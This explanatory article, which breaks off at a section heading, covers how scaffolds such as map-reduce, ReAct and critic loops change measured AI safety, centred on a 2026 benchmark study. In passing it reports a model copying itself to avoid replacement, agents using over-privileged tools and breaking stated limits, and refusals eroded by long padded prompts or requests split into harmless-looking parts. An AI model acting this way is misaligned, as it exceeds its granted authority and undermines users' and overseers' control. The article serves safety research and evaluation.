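# Safety evaluation of scaffolded language models: why map-reduce, ReAct and other deployment configurations change measured risk

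## What a scaffold does and how safety is scored

Safety evaluation of scaffolded language models tests AI systems in the form people use. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Most products wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that controls what text each call to the model receives, what order the calls run in, which tools the model can use and what happens to each output. A customer-service bot, a coding assistant that runs its own tests and a research tool that does a dozen web searches can all use the same model.

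Developers mostly publish safety scores for the model alone. Their model cards, the documents that accompany a release, report how often the model gave a biased, false or needlessly unhelpful answer when a tester sent one question and read one reply. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether such scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold by scoring about 60,000 responses from six models with and without scaffolds. Much of the answer depends on which words of a question the scaffold sends in each call to the model.

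### The model and the deployed system

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a scaffold as the software that lets a model work as an agent by handling its inputs, tool calls and results. According to the guide, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating that software and the model together.

The guide calls this software an "agent harness" and gives "scaffold" as an alternative. People in the field use these terms so loosely that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify them. "Harness" is also ambiguous because an "evaluation harness" is the software that runs the tests and adds up the grades, so a single experiment can use an evaluation harness to test an agent harness.

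Users interact with a deployment configuration, which is the combination of the model, scaffold, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. Two email assistants with the same model and scaffold could carry very different risks if one can send messages without asking and the other can only draft them.

The simplest configuration is the direct call, in which the tester sends one prompt and gets one answer back, with no scaffold. This was the main way of testing earlier language models, and it remains the baseline in scaffold experiments. For direct calls, Gringras put each benchmark's instructions in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, and the test question in the user's message. Scaffolds also need the system prompt for their own working instructions, which can conflict with the benchmark's. In a feasibility test of a scaffold outside the main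 comparison, a restrictive benchmark prompt stopped the scaffold from working in all ten cases.

### One question through four configurations

The item here is an invention, as are all the intermediate texts that follow. It imitates the style of a common bias test.

> Walter, who is 71, and Dev, who is 24, shared the office computer on Monday. On Tuesday their manager found that one of them had deleted the client files by mistake.
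>
> Who deleted the files?
>
> (A) Walter  (B) Dev  (C) Cannot be determined

The passage does not identify who did it, so the right answer is C. A model that picks Walter is probably relying on a stereotype about old people and computers.

In a **direct call**, the model receives the passage, the question and the three options together, with an instruction such as "Answer with one letter." It returns a letter and a scoring program compares it with the key, with no intermediate step where information could be lost.

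**ReAct** is a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a tool call, reads the result and repeats. Yao, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ReAct*. They enlarged the agent's set of possible actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so writing a sentence also counts as an action. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) restates the loop in terms of the context $c_t$, which contains every action and observation before step $t$. The model chooses its next action $a_t$ given that context. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ only extends the context, so $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, whereas a tool call returns an observation.

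On the invented item, the first call receives the whole question and a description of the tools. The model writes a thought ("Both men used the computer; I should check whether the text names one of them") and an action (search the passage for "deleted"), and the scaffold runs the search. The second call receives the original item again, followed by the thought, the action and the sentence the search found, and the model answers C. The model sees the passage and the options in every call because the scaffold only adds to the context.

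The tools in Gringras's version were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. None of them could access outside sources, so the loop gave the model more room to reason but no new information. A ReAct agent with web access is much less contained, because its observations can include text written by strangers.

In the **critic** scaffold, one agent answers, a second reviews the answer, and the first may then revise it. Gringras calls this "multi-agent", though both agents are the same model under different system prompts. For example, the first call receives the whole item and drafts "(A) Walter". The second receives the item, the draft and an instruction to look for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and returns the objection that nothing in the passage points to Walter except his age. A third call receives the item, the draft and the objection, and changes the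 answer to C.

Nothing is lost here either, but the critic's instructions add a reason to suspect any answer that blames a person. That suspicion helps on this item. If the passage also said, "Dev told the manager he had emptied the wrong folder," the right answer would be B, and the same critic might lead the model to change its answer from B to C, which would now be wrong. Gringras's data include changes in both directions, from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong.

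The **map-reduce** scaffold splits the task into sub-questions, has a separate call (a worker) answer each one, and has another call (the reducer) combine the answers. The model itself writes the sub-questions, following one general-purpose instruction to break a task into parts. Here is one way it could handle the invented item.

| Call | Text it receives | Passage present? | Options present? | What it returns |
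|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | The whole item, with an instruction to divide it | Yes | Yes | Three sub-questions |
| Worker 1 | "Walter, 71, and Dev, 24, shared a computer, and one of them deleted the client files. What did each man do?" | Mostly | No | "Both used the computer. One deleted the files." |
| Worker 2 | "Who is more likely to delete files by mistake, a 71-year-old or a 24-year-old?" | No | No | "Probably the older person, if less used to computers." |
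| Worker 3 | "How can an office find out who deleted a file?" | No | No | "Check the login times and the system log." |
| Reducer | The whole item, plus the three answers | Yes | Yes | "(A)" or "(C)" |

Worker 2 gave a reasonable reply to the question it received, which was about age groups in general. It wasn't told that the passage accuses nobody, the fact that made the original question unanswerable. No worker received option C either, so none was reminded that "cannot be determined" was an allowed reply. The reducer receives all the original material, but it also receives a note that the older person probably did it.

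How much of the passage reaches the workers depends on how the splitter phrases the sub-questions. In Gringras's logs of real runs, workers almost never received the options, although they did receive the benchmark's general instructions.

Options can also go missing through carelessness. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found that no model under any framework ever chose "unknown" on the bias test, because the loading program had failed to copy the answer choices into the prompt from a separate field in the dataset. The result looked like a dramatic finding about bias, but Gringras caught the error by reading the exact text the models had received. This check takes little effort, and no summary statistic would have replaced it.

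Real products use task splitting. In a June 2025 post, Anthropic described how the lead agent in its Research feature breaks a user's query into subtasks and hands them to specialised subagents that run in parallel. Each subtask has its own separate context, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in his commentary on the post, which lets the system process far more material than one call could hold. Anthropic said such systems were a poor fit at the time for work in which all the agents need the same context.

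The parts of a three-line test question clearly depend on shared context, so a sensible engineer would not split it. Gringras tests map-reduce on such questions anyway because some business pipelines split every incoming query by default, including sensitive ones. That seems a fair reason, but it means the test evaluates a naive splitter. A well-built research product that copies the full question to every subagent is a different configuration.

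### Four benchmarks, four meanings of "safe"

Gringras used four existing sets of test questions. They are proxy safety benchmarks, meaning they measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy or refusal as an indirect sign of safety. They do not test for severe harms such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), supplies 800 items like the Walter and Dev example, covering nine dimensions of social bias. The safe answer is the "unknown" option if the passage is ambiguous, or the person the deciding fact points to if the passage contains one. An overcautious "cannot be determined" is therefore scored as unsafe when the passage contains the deciding fact, even though the answer is not offensive.

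TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An answer is scored as safe if the model chooses the true option. A model could fail a question because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and it would get the same score as a model that tends to mislead people.

The study combined XSTest and OR-Bench into one set of 500 requests to check whether a model refuses the right things. The model should comply with 375 of these, which are harmless, though many sound alarming (an invented example is asking how to kill a frozen computer program). It should refuse the other 125, which are harmful. The study therefore counts needless refusals and harmful replies together as unsafe.

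The sycophancy set consists of 500 items that an earlier Claude model wrote for Anthropic. In each item, a person with a given profile and a strongly held view asks for the model's opinion. An answer counts as safe if it does not simply side with that person. Because the questions are matters of opinion, a single answer cannot show whether the model deferred to the person or would have given anyone the same opinion.

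So "safe" means unprejudiced reading in the first set, factual accuracy in the second, appropriate refusal in the third and independence from the user in the fourth. Averaging them gives a summary index, as Gringras acknowledges, rather than a measure of one underlying property. Larger sets also count for more in the index. BBQ and TruthfulQA make up about 62% of the 2,617 items, so a scaffold that hurts scores on those two will look bad overall even if it does well on the rest.

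### Two response formats

A tester can ask the same question in multiple-choice format, with answer options, or in open-ended format, without them. Deleting the line with the three options makes the invented item open-ended. To reply "The passage doesn't say", a model then has to come up with that answer unprompted.

For multiple choice, a program extracts the chosen letter and checks it against the key. Open-ended replies have to be read, usually by a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's responses. In the main comparison, Gringras used letter extraction for BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and a judge (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for the refusal requests. When a score differs between the two formats, part of the difference may therefore come from the change in scoring method.

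Letter extraction can record the wrong answer. Meta's Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and may mention option A before choosing option C. Gringras's program therefore took the last valid answer in each response. That rule alone raised Llama 4's score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%.

Sometimes the program can't extract an answer from a response. The evaluator must then either count this parse failure as unsafe or exclude it. Counting it makes sense for someone who runs the system, since an unreadable answer is a failure for whoever needed it. Excluding it gives a somewhat clearer view of the model's own choices, but only for the responses the program could read.

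### Safe rate, risk difference and number needed to harm

Once every response has a verdict, the arithmetic is short. The safe rate is the share of test items on which the response counts as safe under that benchmark's own rule. The risk difference is the safe rate under a scaffold minus the safe rate under direct calls, in percentage points (pp). The number needed to harm, or NNH, is one divided by the size of a fall in the safe rate:

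$$RD = p_{\text{scaffold}} - p_{\text{direct}}, \qquad NNH = \frac{1}{|RD|}$$

Suppose a model gives 900 safe responses to 1,000 items when called directly and 850 inside a scaffold. The safe rate falls from 90% to 85%, so the risk difference is −5 percentage points and the number needed to harm (NNH) is 1 / 0.05 = 20. On average, every 20 queries sent through the scaffold produce one more unsafe response than 20 direct calls would.

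Parse failures can change these figures substantially even when the responses stay the same. If 30 of the scaffold's 150 unsafe responses were counted as unsafe only because they could not be parsed, and the evaluator drops them, the scaffold's safe rate becomes 850 out of 970, or 87.6%. The fall shrinks to 2.4 pp and the NNH rises to 42.

The risk difference is also a net figure. A fall of 5 pp could mean that only 5 items in every 100 changed, all from safe to unsafe, or that 20 changed from safe to unsafe and 15 from unsafe to safe. An operator would want to know which, because in the second case the scaffold is changing 35% of the verdicts.

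People without statistical training can understand NNH, which is why Gringras wants it reported next to safety scores. But it describes the test items rather than a company's actual traffic. Benchmark authors pick questions that are likely to make a model fail, and an office assistant that mostly reformats spreadsheets will get few of them. An NNH of 20 on a bias test therefore does not mean that one in 20 customers gets a biased answer.

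## Theoretical reasons to expect safety to change with the scaffold

A developer who offers a direct-call score as evidence about a product assumes that the score still holds when the model runs inside the product's scaffold. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as compositional: a system will be safe if each of its models is safe in isolation.

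Several papers treat safety as a property of the whole system rather than of the model alone. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) defines the test subject as a model operating through a particular harness in a particular environment, so changing the harness changes what is being tested. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts the model's risks as one part of the system's risks. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) adds that well-behaved models can produce bad outcomes together, for instance by imitating each other or amplifying each other's mistakes.

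The position paper goes further and claims that how information flows between models matters more than how well developers aligned each one. That seems too strong. In Gringras's data, the measured safety of two models moved in opposite directions under the same map-reduce scaffold, so the choice of model also matters. The weaker version of the system view is hard to dispute, but it doesn't predict whether a given scaffold will raise or lower safety. Predicting that requires a mechanism, and researchers have proposed five.

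### Inputs that safety training did not cover

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, question what they call "Scaffold-generalization", the assumption that a model's answers to short test descriptions carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. They make a parallel argument about training:

1. Safety training mostly compares two text replies to one short prompt.
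2. A scaffold changes the model's inputs, the actions open to it, the feedback it receives and the reasoning it does along the way.
3. Models often respond differently even to small changes in a prompt that leave its meaning alone.
4. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in a scaffold.

Their main illustration concerns a model that might copy itself to avoid replacement. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a successor will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly make a copy of itself, and is then asked whether it will. In the agent version, the model has a cluttered workspace with lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a file browser and an email announcing an upgrade. Nobody asks it about copying, and it would have to work out that the email concerns its own replacement. A "no" on the questionnaire therefore gives little information about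 what the model would do as an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young favour safety training inside a scaffold but doubt that it is enough. Once a company sells access to a model, outside developers can put it into any number of scaffolds, most of which the company does not control. Training in one scaffold may not carry over to others, and it costs far more than training on comparisons between pairs of short replies.

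They call their evidence preliminary, and some of it doesn't show that scaffolds change safety. One scaffold they cite raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows only that scaffolds change behaviour a great deal. A more relevant result, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, is that standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also found that general safety training did not reliably teach models to choose the least powerful tool that would do a job.

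None of the four steps says that unfamiliar inputs make behaviour worse. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, offer a reason to expect that they will. They study controllers, rules that turn the observed state of a system into an action. A matrix $Q$ specifies the task, and $K(Q)$ is the best controller for it. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the best controller can change from one task to another:

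$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2) \rVert_F}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert_F}$$

Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the right answer can change arbitrarily more sharply between tasks when the controller must also withstand worst-case disturbances, which is their stand-in for safety. Sharper changes make it harder for an agent that has learned from a few tasks to work out what to do in the rest. They then trained agents, including a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble matching the safe teacher on new tasks.

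The proof is about new tasks, though, and a familiar task in a new scaffold could be an easier case. On present evidence, the generalisation argument allows for safety to either improve or worsen. The argument would no longer be convincing if models kept the same verdict on each item across many scaffolds that were not in their training. A stable average would not be enough, because opposite changes can cancel out.

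### Finishing the task competes with refusing

An agent has a goal to complete, and refusing means failing at it. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, combine this conflict with a second premise, that refusal is fragile. Safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, so refusal depends largely on how the reply begins. In an agent loop, the model begins a new reply at every step, while harmless tool results accumulate after the original request. If both premises hold, refusal should weaken as a run gets longer.

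Some of the supporting research studied older models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in those models to a single pattern in their internal activity. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal in current models may not depend on a single pattern.

The evidence on context length is newer and mixed. When Zhao and colleagues, whom the survey cites, padded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless reasoning, the attack success rate on one model rose from 27% to 80%. The model's attention to the harmful words fell as the padding grew. Disabling the components responsible for the shift left the model unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests a causal link. But when Hadeliya and colleagues padded agent tasks, refusals by Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to 10% at 200,000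 tokens (words or pieces of words), while refusals by GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to 40%. As Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, the work on internal refusal signals tested models on padded prompts, not as working agents.

Scaffolds can also weaken refusal by changing where a request appears. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message. If a scaffold rewrites a user's request as a goal and puts it in the system prompt, the request carries more authority than the user has. Shahriar and colleagues connect this to a web agent that refused more often once researchers turned the rewriting off.

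The tendency to prioritize finishing a task appears even without a harmful request. Yang and colleagues gave models several tools that could each complete the task, and made the lower-privilege ones fail temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 of 544 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35, though a sufficient lower-privilege tool always remained untried. Training can strengthen this tendency. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, rewarded a small model only for work done, on tasks whose instructions stated limits that it could break to gain more reward. The share of attempts in which it finished a restricted task without a violation fell from 72.9% to 25.0%.

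If real agents kept refusing harmful requests throughout long runs, that would count against the argument. A higher score on a refusal benchmark might not count against it, because most requests in a set such as Gringras's are harmless, and a scaffold could raise a model's safe rate there by making it refuse less.

### Harm that depends on permission

A command to delete user 7731 is the same string whether or not an administrator approved the deletion. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, build their case on examples like this. The harm in an abusive message, they argue, is a function of the text, $h_c(\mathrm{out}(a))$, so a model can learn to recognise it. The harm in an action $a$ depends on the authority it uses, $\mathrm{auth}(a)$, and the authority the user granted, $A$. The action oversteps when

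$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A.$$

The model's output does not contain $A$ or show whether the instruction came from the user or from a web page that the agent read. Li and Zhao conclude that nobody can judge such an action from the output alone.

A refusal score has the same gap, because it records only whether a request was malicious and whether the model refused it. Two agents that complete the same harmless task get the same refusal score, even if one has access to a single folder and the other to the whole account. Li and Zhao want evaluators to report separately whether the action did what the user wanted, whether it stayed within the permissions granted, and whether injected instructions influenced it.

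This argument predicts that safety will fall wherever a scaffold supplies powerful tools, even if the model's judgement stays the same and there is no attacker. Narrow tools often require more details, such as which folder or account to use, so broad tools are easier to call. The argument does not apply to harmless tools like those in Gringras's version of ReAct.

Li and Zhao also make a much stronger claim, that action safety "cannot be installed in weights", meaning that no amount of training can produce it. They word this inconsistently, calling such safety only "hard to learn" in the claim's heading but writing beneath it that no training on inputs and outputs can instil it. Most of their evidence comes from three of their own studies. The larger problem is that they assume the model never receives $A$, when a scaffold can write the user's limits into the prompt.

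Shen's experiment covers this case. The instructions stated how much of a resource the agent could use, and one version of the training subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for any violation:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I_c, \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

where $I_c$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the run and 0 otherwise. Safe completion of restricted tasks rose to 91.7%, against 72.9% before training. The model had not just become timid. When the instructions allowed more, it lawfully used more than the old limit in 93.8% of attempts. The restraint also carried over to new wordings and to limits on individual accounts. This was a model of 4 billion parameters on constructed tasks, so the exact figures may not transfer, but the result contradicts a claim of impossibility.

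Telling agents how much privilege each tool has helps even without training. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios of Yang and colleagues on eight models with a short privilege label on each tool. The labels cut premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format that gave response times did not reduce it. On most models, though, the privilege label alone mainly delayed the switch to high-privilege tools until the agent had tried the weaker ones once. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside outside enforcement.

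The strong claim is therefore false as stated, but a weaker one holds. Training cannot teach a model about a permission that nobody has put into its context, and a model that usually respects stated limits may still break them. Both points make the scaffold more important, because it determines what information the model has about its permissions and whether anything checks an action before it runs. The underlying argument would be much weaker if agents overstepped their limits just as often when those limits were in context as when they were not.

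### Calls that receive only a fragment

The safe answer to a question can depend on facts in different parts of it. Let $x$ be a test item, $s(x)$ its safe answer and $g(x)$ the fragment that a worker in a map-reduce scaffold receives. If two items produce the same fragment but have different safe answers,

$$g(x_1) = g(x_2), \qquad s(x_1) \neq s(x_2),$$

then a worker that always gives the same answer to the same fragment must get at least one of them wrong. In the example of the deleted files, the worker that was asked about age groups would have received the same question if the passage had named Dev as the culprit. The same gap permits misuse, since a harmful request can be split into parts that each look harmless.

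This doesn't yet show that the final answer gets worse, because the reducer has at least as much information as a direct call, and an ideal reducer would ignore a worker's bad note. We must also assume that the reducer gives real weight to what the workers wrote, which is plausible because its job is to combine their answers.

A similar effect can occur in an agent that chooses its actions one at a time. Shahriar and colleagues report that a web agent was 20 points more permissive when it chose its steps one by one than when it planned them all at the start, and they attribute the difference to judging each step in isolation.

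If models are less safe when they see only fragments of a question, map-reduce should lower safety. ReAct and critic scaffolds should not lower it for this reason, because they keep the whole question in view. Giving every map-reduce worker the full question should then restore much of the lost safety, and if it didn't, that would be evidence against this explanation.

An exception is when the missing information would have misled the model. On a sycophancy item, for example, a worker that never receives the person's opinion cannot defer to it, so it might answer more independently. We should therefore expect a loss in general, but not necessarily on every benchmark.

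### Scaffolds that catch errors

A model can sometimes recognise a bad answer that it would have given itself. A critic scaffold uses this ability, and an explicit reasoning step gives the model a chance to catch the error before it answers. If these checks fix more answers than they make worse, the scaffold raises safety.

Suppose a share $q$ of first drafts is unsafe. The critic scaffold repairs a share $d$ of those and spoils a share $f$ of the safe ones. The safe rate then changes by

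$$\Delta = qd - (1-q)f.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is unsafe on 10% of items and a critic repairs half of its unsafe drafts. If the critic also makes 5% of the safe drafts unsafe, the safety rate rises by only half a percentage point. If it spoils 6%, the safety rate falls slightly. On a harder test where half the drafts are unsafe, the critic that spoils 5% would raise the safety rate by 22.5 points. Critics should therefore help most where the model does badly alone, provided they can recognise the errors. A critic that is the same model under another prompt may well miss them for the same reason the model made them.

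Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence from deliberative alignment that reasoning can improve safety. In this method, developers train a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers, which makes it better at resisting harmful requests. The gain comes partly from the training, so it is not purely an effect of the scaffold. Gringras cites a contrary result from Jiang and colleagues, who found that longer chains of reasoning reduced safety across 13 models.

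The best evidence that scaffolds can improve safety comes from research that searches for safer designs. Rosser and Foerster used an evolutionary search over multi-agent designs and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. *SHE* (2026) describes a safety harness that its developers revised using records of agents' runs. The average attack success rate fell from 8.6% with the starting version to 5.5%, and the agents did not become less useful. The benefit can depend on which model the harness is used with. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), harnesses developed around a 4-billion-parameter model helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model least, possibly because it could not reliably follow the added guidance.

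These researchers chose their scaffolds for safety, so the results show what a scaffold can achieve, not what an ordinary one does. Li and Zhao's own remedy is also designed for safety. A program outside the model compares each proposed action with the permissions the user granted, then allows it, narrows it or passes it to a person. The case that scaffolds can improve safety would weaken if critics with explicit safety instructions spoiled as many answers as they fixed, even on tests where the model does badly alone.

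### The predictions side by side

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same scaffold, so an average effect near zero could mean either that none of them matters or that they offset each other. The table applies each argument both to scaffolds like Gringras's, whose tools can't do any damage, and to agents with powerful tools.

| Argument | General direction | Map-reduce | ReAct | Critic | Agent with powerful tools |
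|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside safety training | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Task completion against refusal | Loss | Little change, as each worker starts with a short context | Loss that grows with the number of steps | Small loss | Loss, largest in long runs |
| Harm that depends on permission | Loss | No change | No change | No change | Loss, largest where nobody states or checks the limits |
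| Missing information | Loss | Loss | No change | No change | Loss if the agent judges each step alone |
| Catching errors | Gain | Gain only if the reducer corrects the workers | Gain if reasoning exposes the error | Gain, largest where the model does badly alone | Gain if something checks actions before they run |

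## A controlled comparison of four configurations

Testing these predictions requires putting the same questions to the same models with and without a scaffold. Gringras's experiment appears to be the largest to do this. In the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) traced the idea to a joint exercise in late 2024. Testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same maths test on the same model and got different results, because their programs extracted answers differently and set different limits on response length.

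Gringras, a medical doctor, thought that three laboratories disagreeing about one blood sample would have triggered an investigation. The study's design therefore follows clinical trials in several ways. For example, Gringras registered hypotheses before collecting data and removed traces of the scaffold from responses before a model judge graded them.

### Design

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model received all 2,617 benchmark items in all four configurations, which gives

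$$6 \times 4 \times 2{,}617 = 62{,}808$$

responses. Since every configuration faced the same items, no scaffold could look worse just because it got harder questions. Gringras also set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero where possible. GPT-5.2 has no such setting, but leaving that model out changes the map-reduce result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

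Gringras excluded 2,696 responses and analysed the other 60,112. Most of those excluded were 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro has results on only three benchmarks. Another 625 were empty, usually because the model had reached its output limit. In 66 cases the stored prompt belonged to a different item, and the judge failed to grade 5 responses. Unreadable multiple-choice answers stayed in the data and counted as unsafe. A settings error also limited scaffolded calls to 1,024 tokens, the same as direct calls and half of what Gringras had planned. This may have cut off some longer answers inside the scaffolds and made the scaffolds look slightly worse.

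The registered hypotheses were that the safe rate differs between configurations, that the difference depends on the model, that it depends on the benchmark, and that safety declines as scaffolds become more complex. Registration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results. Gringras departed from the plan in places and published a log of the changes. Gringras added Mistral Large 2 and the sycophancy benchmark late, and replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one. These changes seem unlikely to have produced a 7-point effect, but they could matter for effects of less than a point.

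Pooling the data was necessary to find effects that small. With 500 items, a comparison for one model on one benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 percentage points and would usually miss a much smaller one.

Gringras also ran a control test of 500 questions about AI and machine learning that were unrelated to safety, such as whether the model uses a certain internal mechanism. No scaffold significantly lowered accuracy on them, which suggests that map-reduce does not simply make models worse at everything. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the verdicts on these questions still changed, but almost as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average accuracy.

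### The scaffolds as built

Gringras's ReAct scaffold allowed up to five rounds of thought and action, but it called the model again only if the model asked for a tool. The model did so in 3,517 (24%) of the 14,441 records that logged whether it did. In the rest, it wrote its reasoning and answer in a single call. Gringras therefore describes the scaffold as closer to a prompt for step-by-step reasoning than to a ReAct agent in a real product. Because most runs had only one step, the experiment is a limited test of the argument that pressure to finish a task weakens refusal over many steps.

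The critic scaffold allowed one review and one revision, while map-reduce used more calls. The 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras logged on three of the models took 723 calls, or nearly five per question. All of these runs had at least one worker, 148 had at least two, and 125 had at least three.

The scaffolds also differ in their prompts. ReAct calls, workers and the reducer received the benchmark's instructions plus the scaffold's. The splitter and the critic received only the scaffold's instructions. Each comparison therefore tests an arrangement of calls together with its prompts, and the main experiment can't separate their effects.

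### Pooled results

| Configuration | Safe rate | Risk difference in pp (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | NNH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 0.96 (0.92 to 0.99) | 133 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 0.64 (0.61 to 0.68) | 14 |

For map-reduce, the number needed to harm is

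$$NNH = \frac{1}{0.073} \approx 13.7,$$

which rounds to 14. On this mix of questions, sending 14 queries through the map-reduce scaffold produced about one more unsafe response than sending them directly. The ends of the interval correspond to an NNH of about 12 and about 16. ReAct and the critic have the same rounded risk difference but different NNHs because Gringras calculated the NNHs from unrounded figures.

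Gringras calculated the intervals for the risk differences by drawing 2,617 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the difference between configurations. Gringras repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each sample kept all the responses to an item together, because an item that is hard for one configuration tends to be hard for the others. A cruder calculation that ignores this gives an interval for ReAct of −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero, so the evidence that ReAct has any effect depends on matching responses by item.

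The odds ratio needs more explanation. The odds of a safe response are the safe rate divided by the unsafe rate, so they are 0.759/0.241 = 3.15 for direct calls and 0.686/0.314 = 2.18 for map-reduce. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.69, not the 0.64 in the table. Gringras's figure comes from a logistic regression,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{safe}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{scaffold}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{benchmark}},$$

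where the odds ratio is $e^{\beta_{\text{scaffold}}}$. This compares responses from the same model on the same benchmark, while the raw ratio lumps easy and hard benchmarks together and so comes out closer to 1.

An odds ratio of 0.64 means the odds of a safe response fell by 36%. The number of safe responses fell by only about a tenth, so the ratio is easy to misread. The number of unsafe responses rose by about 30%, from 24.1 to 31.4 per hundred.

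The pooled loss gives larger benchmarks more weight, and map-reduce caused its greatest loss on the largest, TruthfulQA. If all four benchmarks had equal weight, the loss would be about 5 pp and the NNH about 20. Neither weighting is more correct, so the pooled NNH of 14 is best read as a rough estimate.

The critic's result gives little support to the argument that scaffolds catch errors. If the critic scaffold's first drafts were as safe as direct answers, 24.1% of them were unsafe. If the critic then repaired a tenth of those, it must also have made about 4% of the safe drafts unsafe to end with a safety rate 0.8 pp below that of direct calls. The critic had instructions to look specifically for the faults that the benchmarks measure, but on average this did not help.

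### Significant and equivalent at once

If an experiment finds no significant difference between a scaffold and direct calls, the scaffold may do no harm, or the experiment may be too small to detect the harm. An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish these cases because it only checks whether the results are compatible with no effect.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and then assumes that the true effect is at least that large until the data rule it out. Gringras set the margin at 2 pp and used the standard procedure of two one-sided tests, one for each of these assumptions:

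$$RD \le -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad RD \ge +\Delta.$$

The scaffold counts as equivalent to direct calls if both one-sided tests are significant at the 5% level. This happens when the 90% interval for the risk difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

For ReAct, the 90% interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30. It is entirely below zero, so the loss is statistically significant ($p = 0.017$ after correction for three comparisons). It is also entirely inside the margin, so ReAct counts as equivalent. These findings are compatible because the loss is probably real and probably smaller than 2 pp. The critic's interval, −1.37 to −0.28, leads to the same two findings. Map-reduce falls far outside the margin.

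Gringras chose a margin of 2 pp as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. With a margin of 1 pp, neither ReAct nor the critic would have passed. A loss of 2 pp means one more unsafe response in every 50 queries, which is much more serious if the response is a working recipe for a poison than if it is a needless refusal. A fixed margin is also more lenient for models that start out very safe. A fall in the safety rate from 98% to 96% doubles the number of unsafe responses, while a fall from 70% to 68% increases it by only a fifteenth.

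Equivalence has still been the steadier of the two findings. In a February 2026 policy brief, Gringras put the critic's effect at −0.6 pp, which was equivalent but not significant ($p = 0.066$). In the October version of the paper, the effect is −0.8 pp, which is both equivalent and significant. A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that the critic scaffold went from harmless to harmful in eight months, though the estimate moved by only 0.2 pp. ReAct's effect also loses significance if Gemini is left out, and the estimate shrinks to −0.4 pp.

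Gringras also ran the equivalence test for each scaffold on each benchmark separately, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed, so equivalence on the pooled average doesn't mean equivalence on each benchmark.

### A drop at map-reduce, not a gradual decline

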